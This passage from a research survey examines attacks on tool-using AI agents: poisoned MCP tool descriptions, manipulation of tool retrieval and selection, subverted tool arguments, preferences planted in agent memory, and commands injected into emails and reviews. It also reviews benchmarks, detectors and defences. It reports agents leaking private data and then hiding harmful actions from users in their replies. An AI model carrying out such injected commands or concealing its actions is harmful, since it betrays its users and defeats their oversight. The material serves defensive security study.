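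The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a usable result, which gives the published rate of 22.9%. Of the 9,720 runs in total, 237 ended in errors such as service failures, and the researchers skipped another 268, mostly because some frameworks couldn't run GPT-5.5. Leaving out the errors makes little difference to the overall rate, which would have been 24.9% if every error had been a successful attack and 22.4% if every error had been a failure.

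It matters more for Claude Fable 5, which had the lowest rate, 0.4% (two successes in 465 runs). In many other runs, a content filter at the model's provider rejected the request before the model produced anything, and the researchers classed these runs as errors. Counting them as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, but this is an extreme assumption because the filter had stopped them.

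In 1,371 of the successes, the only evidence was a dispatched tool call, the weakest of the three kinds described earlier. In 1,067 of these, the model called a tool on the malicious server itself. In the experiment, that tool recorded the call and sent nothing onwards, but a real attacker who ran the server would already have whatever the model put in the arguments. The share of confirmed thefts therefore depends partly on how the researchers built the test.

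Of the 45 scenarios, 26 put the attack directly in a tool description, and these had a success rate of 27.2%. Many of the successful attacks used only simple, plainly worded instructions. Instructions written in invisible characters failed in all 209 runs.

Nine of the 12 frameworks had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the nine was a direct connection to the model with no framework at all, at 25.3%, so the other eight added almost no protection. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' code and found none that checked the content of descriptions. The other three had unusual rates for reasons unrelated to any such check:

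- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so the attack failed before the model saw it.
- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed, although the models still wrote them.
- smolagents (34.4%) presents tools as Python code. The researchers suspect that models have had less training to resist attacks in that form.

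The evidence that the nine frameworks are similar is slightly weaker than it looks. For five of them, including smolagents, the researchers merged the two servers' tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version whenever two tools had the same name, because the framework would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools. In ordinary use, some of those frameworks might block a few of the attacks that Pydantic AI blocked. The average also hides differences for individual models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, whose success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine frameworks.

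Even so, the model mattered far more than the framework, as the range from 0.4% to 49.7% across models shows. Claude Opus 4.8 fell for 8 attacks in 530 runs and explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description.

Claude Sonnet 5 had a similarly low rate, with 10 successful attacks in 527 runs. In four of those ten, the model wrote that it had found a prompt injection and then made the harmful call. Four runs are too few to estimate how common this is, but they suggest that some attacks succeed even after the model has identified them, so a developer can't assume that an agent has stopped because its output contains a warning.

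### Are abler models easier to poison?

Wang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that more capable models were often more susceptible to the attack, because it exploits their skill at following instructions. A year later, Shaikh and Montaruli compared newer models.

| Comparison | Success rate for the first | Success rate for the second | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B without and with reasoning | 23.7% | 58.5% | Wang and colleagues |
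| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 14.1% | 24.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B and 235B, both with reasoning | 58.5% | 50.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 | 14.5% | 1.9% | Shaikh and Montaruli |
| Mistral Large 2 and Large 3 | 21.6% | 43.7% | Shaikh and Montaruli |

The strongest evidence from 2025 was that turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points for all four sizes of Qwen3. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable was weaker even then. Llama's larger model was more vulnerable than its smaller one, but Qwen3's 14B model was less vulnerable than both the 8B model and the two larger ones.

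The 2026 results show that the claim doesn't hold as a general rule. Anthropic's newest models were among the most capable in the test and had the lowest attack success rates, all under 2%, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for its previous generation. Among Mistral's models, the newer and larger ones had higher rates. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most plausible explanation is how much each developer invests in alignment training. Another possible explanation is that the newer Claude models had seen similar attacks in training, since the scenarios came from published techniques. If so, unfamiliar attacks might succeed against them more often.

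The original claim is probably partly true. A model has to be fairly capable to connect a condition in one tool's description with a user's request and then call a different tool correctly. An attack may fail on a weak model because the model misses the instruction or can't carry it out. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so some of the low attack success rates they found may have the same cause. DeepSeek-R1 is a likely example. Attacks on it succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% in their study, a gap too large to be ordinary variation. The attacks and definitions of success also differed, so we can't infer much about the model from either number alone.

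### When the grader knows which runs were poisoned

All these rates depend on a program that checks whether an attack succeeded. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own experiment and found that their program had given misleading results. They had run four small open models with clean and poisoned tool information and recorded 10,200 results. Attacks appeared to succeed only with the poisoned versions, as a researcher would hope.

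However, the grading program used the label "poisoned" as one of its inputs. If a model called two tools in a poisoned run, the program could record a successful attack even when the user's task required both calls, although it counted the same behaviour as harmless in a clean run. When Ahmed and Abbas regraded the runs without the label, they found that in 58 of the 70 results the program had classed as successful or attempted hijacks, the model had correctly completed the authorised task.

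The number of results was misleading too. The 10,200 results came from only 180 distinct requests, which were based on 15 tasks. The models always gave the same output for the same input, so repeating a run added no information. In 84 of the 180 requests, the model's output didn't fit the required format. One model never produced a usable output, which could easily be mistaken for perfect resistance to the attack.

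The corrected results still contained real attacks. In three requests, the agent sent a protected note to an unauthorised destination, and the text that arrived matched the original exactly. In a fourth, the agent forwarded harmless weather information without authorisation. All four cases came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Ahmed and Abbas propose testing other studies by swapping the label on the same recorded behaviour and seeing whether the verdict changes. Shaikh and Montaruli's verdicts should pass, because they depend on whether a call contained the secret or the researchers' address, or read the planted file. Shaikh and Montaruli also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand, and a second full run gave nearly the same overall success rate. Their study has no runs without an attack, which leaves some doubt about the 290 successes in which the agent only read the planted file. A few models might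 have opened it while doing the user's task. Counting all 290 as failed attacks would lower the overall success rate to about 20%.

Tests can also differ from real use in length. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, gave agents a 20-round task and a poisoned tool description that told them to call a malicious tool whenever a certain piece of corrupted text appeared. They varied the round in which the text appeared. Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes called the tool when the text appeared in early rounds, but the attack's success rate soon dropped to near zero in later rounds. Single-turn tests such as MCPTox may therefore overstate the danger late in a long task, at least for simple attacks. Zhou and colleagues also developed a version of the attack that kept working for longer, so developers can't count on the effect fading.

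### What scanners catch and miss

Tool descriptions arrive as text before any task begins, so scanning them for suspicious instructions seems natural. Ten days after publishing the attack, Invariant Labs released a scanner for poisoned and changed descriptions, announced in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025).

Shaikh and Montaruli tested their own basic scanner on their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. The scanner flagged any description that contained a typical instruction pattern (such as a command followed by a tool name or web address), contained encoded text, or was longer than 500 characters.

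The scanner caught 20 of the 45 scenarios (44%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the harmless descriptions (7.2%). Every catch came from the instruction patterns, and the other two checks added only false alarms. Some of the 25 missed attacks weren't in a description. Others stated the instruction as a policy or used another language, and no list of patterns can cover every such rewording.

Six of the nine false alarms were for descriptions that mentioned another tool on the same server, for example to recommend it for a certain kind of file. Such advice is useful to a model, but it looks much like the opening of an attack. Making the patterns stricter would flag more of these descriptions, and more attacks would be missed if the patterns were looser.

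More sophisticated scanners have the same difficulty. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) tested several, including some that use a language model as a judge, on descriptions that attackers had optimised to get an agent to choose their tool. Against one type of attack, the best scanner detected 6.36% of the descriptions. Another scanner, a general prompt-injection detector, also flagged harmless descriptions, because explanations of how to use a tool naturally resemble instructions. These attacks aimed only to get a tool chosen, and a description that merely praises a tool contains less for a scanner to detect than one that tells an agent to steal files. Even so, the results suggest that scanning alone is not a reliable defence.

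### Who should check

A scanner that catches 44% of known attacks at almost no cost would be better than nothing, yet none of the frameworks had one. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports with four organisations, and all five were rejected. The reasons differed:

- The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that protection against changed descriptions should come from the host reviewing tool calls.
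- LangChain, which publishes the most widely downloaded framework in the study, replied that its library should pass on the server's information exactly as received and was the wrong place for validation. It rejected a second report as well.
- Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes such servers as trusted.
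- deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, likewise expects users to vet outside servers.

Microsoft's argument is reasonable for a server that runs on the user's own machine. The user has installed that server as a program, and unless something restricts it, a malicious one could read the private file without involving the model. The argument is much weaker for a server on another company's computers. That server can't read the user's files directly, so a poisoned description may be its only way to get them. Users also can't easily vet it, because they can't inspect the code it runs and its publisher can change the description at any time.

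LangChain's position is also reasonable, since a library that silently altered descriptions could break legitimate tools. But a library could compare hashes and warn about a change without altering the descriptions. Given these replies, developers who want descriptions checked have to add the check to their applications. deepset did commit to explaining the risk more clearly in its documentation.

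## Descriptions that change which tool is chosen and what it is given

Scanners for poisoned tool descriptions mostly look for instructions to the model. An attacker who only wants the model to choose a certain tool, or to pass it a certain value, may not need to include any instructions.

Suppose the office assistant has two tools from different publishers that can delete old drafts, and the user asks it to do so. One tool moves drafts to a folder where the user can recover them for 30 days, and the other erases them. Either would satisfy the request as worded, so the model chooses based on the tools' descriptions. If the first is described as "moves drafts to a recovery folder" and the second as "the fastest and most thorough way to delete old drafts", the model may pick the second because its wording is closer to the user's. That description could be entirely true, but the user may not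 find out that the drafts were erased until they want one back.

### Choosing a tool in two steps

An agent with four tools can read all four descriptions. A catalogue of thousands won't fit in the context, so many systems first retrieve a short list. An embedding model turns the request and each tool's description into lists of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The retriever ranks the tools by how close they are to the request and passes the top few to the model, which selects one or none. Jawad and Brunel (2026), in *ToolFlood*, write R*ₖ*(*q*; *T*) for the *k* tools in catalogue *T* that are closest to request *q*. The model can select only from that set, so for any tool *t*

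P(*t* chosen) = P(*t* on the short list) × P(*t* chosen, given that it is on the short list)

If the erasing tool is shortlisted for 90% of the ways people ask to delete drafts, and the model picks it in half of those cases, it handles 45% of the requests. An attacker can try to raise either rate.

ToolHijacker, which Jiawen Shi and colleagues published in April 2025, targets both retrieval and selection with a single malicious tool document. The attacker picks a task and searches for text that the retriever will shortlist for many wordings of that task and the model will then choose over the legitimate tools. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a two-phase optimisation, with one phase for each step. The attacker doesn't have the victim's retriever or model, so has to optimise against stand-ins. Jawad and Brunel note that the attack weakens when the stand-in model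 differs too much from the real one.

Jia and colleagues adapted only the selection half of ToolHijacker for their own purposes and tested it. The agent picked the malicious tool for 69–85% of simulated users, each of whom also had three to five legitimate tools. According to Jawad and Brunel, however, ToolHijacker's descriptions typically resemble prompt injections, which may help a scanner detect them.

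### Small edits that win the selection

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried a subtler method that changes a tool's name and description but not its parameters. They took ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, and five real tools for each. An agent with no preference would choose each tool 20% of the time. An attacking model rewrote one tool's name and description, measured how often the agent chose that tool across 100 requests, and tried again, for ten rounds.

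They compared this with four fixed sentences of praise added to the original description. They also tested a defence in which the agent's model first rewrote every description in neutral language. The table gives the share of requests that went to the promoted tool.

| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | Fixed praise | ToolTweak, neutral rewrite | Fixed praise, neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
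| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 48.6% | 30.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% | 63.3% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% | 27.2% | 20.4% |

The fixed praise did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models, so an attacker hardly needs an optimiser. However, the praise included advice to call the tool whenever possible, which is close to a command. More of ToolTweak's effect remained after the neutral rewrite, likely in part because the rewrite didn't change the tools' names. In a side test, two otherwise identical tools whose names ended in "1" and "2" had very different selection rates.

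These numbers probably overstate the attack's effect somewhat, because they are the best of ten rounds for each tool. Descriptions written for one model also worked unevenly on others. DeepSeek chose the promoted tool about 60% of the time whichever model had written the description, while Gemini and Llama mostly chose it 20–40% of the time. When Jia and colleagues adapted ToolTweak to their own test, the agent chose the promoted tool for only 20–22% of users, about the rate expected by chance. They used a small attacking model and also asked it to extract private text, so this wasn't a straight replication, but the effect clearly depends a lot on the set-up.

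### Crowding honest tools out of the short list

In ToolTweak, the attacker's tool competes with honest tools that the agent can still see. Jawad and Brunel's attack keeps the honest tools off the short list. The attacker publishes many tools whose descriptions are close to likely requests, and once *k* of these are closer to a request than any honest tool, they fill the whole list. The agent might then not see the tool that deletes drafts recoverably, however good its description is.

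They tested this on ToolBench, a catalogue of 11,759 tools, with the agent choosing from a short list of five. For each of ten tasks, they wrote 150 requests, used 100 to plan the attack, and kept 50 for testing. With an average of 145 added tools, about 1.2% of the catalogue, the attacker's tools filled the entire short list for 91% of the test requests. The agent picked one of them 94.6% of the time with GPT-4o, 95.0% with GPT-5-mini and 96.1% with GPT-4o-mini. The model made little difference because the short list usually contained only the attacker's tools. The placement of the added tools mattered far more than their number, since 200 tools with no particular target won at most 1% of requests.

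The 145 tools targeted one task at a time, and the test requests came from the same task as the planning requests. An attacker would need many more tools to take over a catalogue for every kind of request. The attacker also has to guess the length of the short list. When the attacker planned for five tools and the system retrieved ten, the list contained no legitimate tools for only 52% of requests, although the agent still picked an attacker's tool 80% of the time.

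Whether anyone can publish 145 tools depends on the catalogue. Jawad and Brunel argue that publishing in open catalogues, such as the official MCP Registry, requires little more than a free GitHub account or a cheap domain name, and that these catalogues usually act on abuse only after it happens. The researchers exclude vetted company catalogues from their threat model.

They also tested six defences against 100 added tools, with GPT-4o making the selection. Without a defence, the agent picked an attacker's tool for 84.8% of requests. A prompt-injection filter made no difference, because the descriptions contained no instructions. Ranking tools partly by reputation reduced the rate to 68.8%. Limiting each publisher to two of the five places on the short list worked best, reducing the rate to 41.4% and preventing the attacker from filling the list. But the test gave the attacker only one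 publisher account, and someone with three could fill the list again. The limit is therefore useful mainly where creating a new publisher identity takes real money or effort.

### The right tool with the wrong argument

An agent can choose a suitable tool and still do damage by giving it the wrong input. Suppose a user asks to delete drafts more than a year old, and the agent picks a tool with a "minimum age" parameter. If the tool's description leads the agent to enter zero days, the tool will work as its publisher built it and delete every draft in the mailbox.

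In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often a poisoned description could get an agent to call the attacker's tool with a value the attacker chose. They tested six models on three benchmarks and counted an attack only if none of five detectors had flagged the description. On average, 93.8% of attacks succeeded on MCP Security Bench, 81.5% on MCP-SafetyBench and 63.8% on tasks from MCPTox. Attacks on the MCPTox tasks were harder because the user had already stated the value, such as the path of the file to read, and the agent had to replace it with the attacker's.

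The highest figure, from MCP Security Bench, should be given the least weight because it seems to be based on only 16 of the study's 109 tasks. Results on that benchmark differ in steps of about 6 percentage points, which is roughly one task in 16. The MCPTox figure seems to be based on about 75 tasks and is probably more reliable.

Arguments can also leak private information, because a server receives whatever the model puts in a call to one of its tools. Jia and colleagues studied malicious tools whose descriptions lead the agent to include the user's request, the earlier conversation or the list of installed tools in the call. On Qwen-3-8B, the model they had optimised against, the agent selected the malicious tool for 86–92% of test users, depending on which of these the attacker wanted. When it selected the tool, it copied the user's request almost word for word. For the tool list, it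 passed on about 65% of the names on average.

On six other models, including GPT-5.1, the agent selected the malicious tool for 56–85% of users. The most realistic test used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 20 tools to choose from. It picked the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, compared with about five expected by chance, and then disclosed most of the text that the attacker wanted. The attack was much weaker there than in the simulations, but it would still be a serious leak if a tool obtained a fifth of its users' conversations. In all these tests, the user had already installed the malicious tool.

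### When the poisoned tool is never called

In implicit tool poisoning, as in the shadowing experiment with Cursor, the agent never calls the poisoned tool and instead misuses a legitimate one that has more privileges. In the drafts example, a third tool that only checks spelling might falsely state in its description that the recovery folder is out of service. Although this claim isn't an order, it gives the model a reason to use the erasing tool, which is legitimate and has the user's permission to erase.

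MCPTox counted only harm done through legitimate tools. MCP-ITP, by Li and colleagues, automatically writes tool descriptions for this kind of attack. Dai and colleagues rebuilt it from its published account because there was no official code, and changed its goal from redirecting tool calls to altering their arguments. This altered version succeeded without detection 70.9%, 37.0% and 18.8% of the time on the three benchmarks, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the original works.

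### Preferences that outlast the session

A bad choice can outlast the session, because many agents have a memory, a store of notes that they keep between sessions and retrieve when a note seems relevant. Suppose the assistant uses the erasing tool once, the user seems satisfied, and the assistant records that this user prefers it. When the user makes the same request next month, the software retrieves the note and places it in the model's context, where it looks like the user's own preference for erasing. Correcting the tool's description wouldn't help, because the recorded preference no longer depends on it.

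Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, tested a closely related attack through the agent's memory. They took 36 tools from each of two agent frameworks and gave each tool a safe and a risky version. The agent's instructions favoured the safe version, and the risky one was labelled harmful. The researchers then had the agent store a preference for the risky version, cleared the conversation, and gave it an ordinary task in a new session. GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the risky version in 97.2–100% of trials. They never used it when the memory was empty or held only harmless notes.

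The default system prompt favoured the attack by including an instruction to put stored preferences ahead of the agent's default guidelines. But the rate stayed at 94.4% or above when the researchers removed that instruction, which they tried in only one framework. It also stayed high, at 91.7–100%, when they added 100 harmless notes to the memory. When the agent summarised each conversation before storing it, the preference got into memory only 61–64% of the time, but whenever it did, the attack worked.

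Telling the agent that it had made a mistake had no lasting effect. It went back to the risky tool on later tasks while the note remained in memory. In some cases, it helped to store the developer's rules separately from the user's preferences and instruct the agent that the rules come first. With that change, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the risky tool in 2.8% of trials in one framework and 58.3% in the other. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 63.9% and 100%. Because the results vary this much, developers should test the change with their own model and framework before relying on it.

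An agent that follows its user's stored preferences is, in a sense, working properly. The danger is that an attacker may have caused those preferences to be saved. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who can talk to the agent normally and get it to save something. Their results show how strongly a saved preference influences the agent, but much less about how easily an outsider could plant one in the memory of someone else's agent.

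### Why persuasion is hard to detect

Sneh and colleagues compare tool-selection attacks to search engine optimisation, in which website owners adjust their pages to rank higher in search results. The comparison is uncomfortable because much of that work is legitimate. A company that earns money each time an agent calls its tool has good reason to test several descriptions and keep the one agents choose most often. This is nearly the whole ToolTweak procedure, and the company could follow it without writing anything false.

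A detector that reads only the description therefore lacks the facts it needs to tell an honest claim from bait. A publisher may call a tool "the most thorough way to delete old drafts" because it really is thorough, or just to get agents to call it. To find out which, someone would have to run the tool or know something about who made it.

Four detectors missed 97–100% of the 200 malicious descriptions that Jia and colleagues tested. Sneh and colleagues tried perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, which can expose the garbled strings that some automated attacks produce. The promotional descriptions had slightly lower perplexity on average than the originals. They were also much longer, and length and perplexity together separated the two groups fairly well. An attacker who knew about such a check could presumably write shorter descriptions.

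A stricter detector raises more false alarms, because honest descriptions also read like instructions. Dai and colleagues found that DataSentinel flagged 85.5–100% of harmless descriptions, and they dropped it from their study. Jia and colleagues ran a detector of the same name and reported false alarms on 0–1%. The two teams used different harmless descriptions, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. Differences in how they set up the detector may matter more. A developer would have to measure false alarms on their own tools before trusting either figure.

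Checking a call before it is sent helps only partly. Dai and colleagues tested a filter that strips unnecessary data from outgoing calls. When a blunt command in the tool's description put the path of a private key into a call, the filter restored the file the user had asked for. When the description presented the same path as the tool's normal setting, the filter left it in place. The filter was a language model that used the poisoned description to judge the call.

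Training a model to be more suspicious can also make it worse at choosing tools. After Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on examples of their own attack, the attack's success rate fell from 84.4% to 37.8%, but the model's score for choosing tools correctly when there was no attack also fell, from 93.3% to 78.0%.

Relying less on what publishers write is probably more promising. The assistant's developer could find out which of the two draft tools erases drafts, record that outside the descriptions, and have the software offer the one that leaves drafts recoverable by default. Fixed limits on arguments, covered in a later section, also reduce reliance on descriptions.

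*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) provides some indirect support for this. Wu and Lim tested Jev, a model that writes no text and only picks from a list of actions defined by the developer. The attacker could alter a tool result but not the names, descriptions or order of the actions. Jev picked the attacker's action in 9 of 510 cases (1.8%), and in 3.5% after the attacker used Jev's reported probabilities to refine the text. Wu and Lim didn't run a text-generating model on the same cases, so the low rates may be due more to Jev itself than to the fixed descriptions.

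## Commands placed in tool results

An attacker can put a command in something the agent will read while it works, such as an email or a product review. Unlike a poisoned tool description, this doesn't require the user to connect the attacker's server first.

### From an email to a write tool

Suppose an attacker wants a user's sales forecast and knows the user's email address. The attacker sends what looks like an ordinary business email, except that one paragraph asks the reader to find the latest forecast and post it to a certain web address. When the user asks the office assistant to summarise the day's mail, the inbox tool brings this email into the context with the rest.

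The model should mention the request in its summary and do nothing else about it. But if it treats the paragraph as part of its task, because it misidentifies the source of the text or gives it too much weight, it calls the search tool to find the forecast and then the posting tool to send it. Both calls have the right form, so the software runs them. The posting tool is a write tool, so the forecast has left the company once that call runs. The model then writes the summary, and the user may see nothing wrong with it.

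### Harm that looks like part of the job

An assistant asked to summarize mail has no obvious reason to post a file to an unknown address, so a model that compares each tool call with the user's request has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong. An attacker can lower that chance by choosing a harmful action closer to the requested task.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give an example from a public competition they ran. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One of the emails, disguised as marketing, contains instructions to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Mail assistants often mark messages as read, and the log would list only mail tools, so the user would notice the harm only if they knew the deadline message existed.

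All the harmful actions in the competition were related to the agent's task in this way, so its results can't show how much the closeness helped. *AdapTools* provides some evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the reasoning of models that had resisted attacks and found that a common reason for refusing was that the requested action had nothing to do with the user's task. They then compared attacks that asked for a randomly chosen harmful tool with attacks that asked for one resembling the agent's likely next step. For an agent ordering coffee, the closer tool might transfer money rather than delete a file. Asking for the closer tool raised the attack success rate from 21.4% to 26.1% on GPT-4.1 and from 52.7% to 60.6% on Qwen3-8B. These gains are modest, and some of the difference could come from certain tools being easier to trigger for other reasons.

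### InjecAgent

Researchers began to measure these attacks systematically in 2024. *INJECAGENT* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 test cases. Every request needs a tool that returns text an outsider could have written. Of the attacker instructions, 30 are for direct harm and 32 are for stealing data. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews contains an instruction to book an appointment.

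Each test starts just after the agent has fetched the attacker's text. A direct-harm attack succeeds if the model's next step is to call the harmful tool. A data-theft attack succeeds only if the model fetches the private data and then sends it to the attacker. No real tools run during the tests, and GPT-4 makes up the private data that the model fetches.

A GPT-4 agent that wrote out its reasoning before each call fell for 24% of the attacks. The rate rose to 47% when the researchers began each injected instruction with a fixed sentence telling the model to ignore everything else. The same sentence cut the rate for Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%, perhaps because it made the attack easier to recognise. In attacks that aimed to steal private data, GPT-4 fetched the data about a third of the time, and once it had done so, it sent the data 98% of the time. A model that has carried out the first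 step of such an attack seems unlikely to stop before the second.

The researchers paired every user request with every injected instruction, so most of the harmful actions had little to do with what the user wanted. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of harder attacks, in which the harmful action is closely related to the user's request. Its attack success rate also doesn't measure whether an agent that resists attacks is still useful.

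### AgentDojo and its two kinds of score

*AgentDojo* (2024), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, tests whether an agent completes the user's task and whether an attacker achieves their goal. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace) and 629 security test cases, each combining a user task with an attacker's goal. The agent's calls change the simulation, so a bank transfer moves money between accounts. When the agent finishes, a program checks the result for both outcomes.

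Besides the attack success rate, this produces two measures of usefulness:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- **Utility under attack** is the share it completes when the tool results contain an injection.

A defense should be judged on how many harmless tasks the agent still completes as well as on how many attacks succeed, since an agent that did nothing would resist every attack. In *CT0* (2026), an unprotected agent completed 23 of 32 harmless tasks and fell for 16 of 64 attacks. One security filter cut the successful attacks to 4, but the agent then completed only 13 of the harmless tasks. With another filter, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent still completed 22 tasks. The two filters would look about equally good if judged only on attack success.

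A model's caution can also look like resistance to injection, even without a filter. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default system prompt. The transcripts showed that the model often put off financial actions when some details were missing. The researchers had to tell it that it had enough information to act before they could get a useful measurement.

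### What has replaced the 2024 scores

The GPT-4 figures from InjecAgent are for a model that few developers would now choose for an agent. AgentDojo is still in use, and its newer scores vary widely. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), attacks on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss succeeded 28.5% of the time, about twice the 13.2% that *AgentDrift* (2026) cites for an older GPT-4o-class agent. The rate for gpt-oss was 64% on banking tasks and 7% on office workspace tasks, so the overall figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

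The fixed wording of the attacks is a bigger problem. Developers can train a model or build a filter against known attacks, so a low score may mean only that the agent resists those attacks. *AgentDrift* describes work by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, in which a simple filter on tool results reduced the attack success rate to zero on four public benchmarks. They concluded that the benchmarks needed strengthening. *AgentDrift* also describes AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose creators point out that a defence can do well on the older ones by ignoring every third-party instruction. In practice most such instructions are harmless and useful, so an agent with that defence would be a poor assistant.

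Newer tests therefore tend to let the attacker adapt. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the attacker rewrites the injected text after each try, learning from the agent only whether the attack worked.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, used a more realistic setting. They gave OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine, working email and chat test accounts, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They tried 169 attacks with each of five models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

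All 15 attacks sent through group chats succeeded, so they account for 15 of the 18 successes at the lowest rate. In these attacks a stranger addressed the agent directly, and agent software may pass such messages to the model in a role that carries instructions. That is closer to letting an unauthorised person use the agent than to hiding a command in a tool result. Without the group chats, success rates range from about 2% to 23%.

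### The public competition

Human attackers can try ideas that no benchmark contains. Dziemian and colleagues describe a three-week competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The company Gray Swan AI ran it, with sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved ordinary tool use, 15 involved coding, and 8 had the agent operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

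Each scenario was a conversation that stopped just before the agent read the attacker's text. The participant filled in one blank, such as the body of an email or a comment in a file, and watched what the agent did. The interface hid the models' names. About 3.2% of attempts (8,648) succeeded.

#### Hiding the action from the user

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. Dziemian and colleagues included the second condition because users tend to read only the final answer, and the log of an agent's calls is usually too long to check. In one scenario, the user asked for a five-star product review, and the attacker had to get the agent to post a one-star review and tell the user that it had posted five stars.

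A program checked whether the agent had made the harmful call, and a language model scored the final answer. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the program, and two used only the language model, so not every scenario required concealment.

This requirement makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the check on the final answer. For Claude Opus 4.5, about a quarter passed, so its attack success rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The user might have had a chance to notice the other three-quarters, but could not recall an email that had already been sent.

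#### Rates by model and setting

Every model was vulnerable to some attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Scores on a test of scientific knowledge were only weakly related to these rates, and the researchers think resistance to attacks depends more on how a developer trains its models than on their general ability.

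Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time in tool use, 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training data. If that is right, the difference is weak evidence that coding is a safer task for an agent.

A model can be vulnerable in many scenarios even if individual attack attempts rarely succeed. Participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These counts exclude four scenarios from a pilot round.

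The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The rest count as failures. About 13% of the submitted attacks succeeded.

#### How far the rates apply to real attacks

The participants knew much more than a real attacker usually would. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew the exact call and arguments they had to trigger. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant doesn't know what the user has asked for, which tools are connected or what the files are called. The organisers also asked developers to switch off the filters that normally surround their models, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning.

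For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn. That is broadly fair, but the bound isn't strict, because the concealment requirement lowered the rates and more skilled or persistent attackers might have done better. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results reflect the abilities of a fairly small group.

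The models are also no longer the newest. When the researchers later reran a set of successful attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes another benchmark in which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. Progress has been uneven across attack routes, however. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that injections typed directly into a chat rarely worked on GPT-5.6, but those that arrived through tools worked more often.

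#### Attacks transfer in one direction

The rerun tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks rarely transferred from weaker models to robust ones. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

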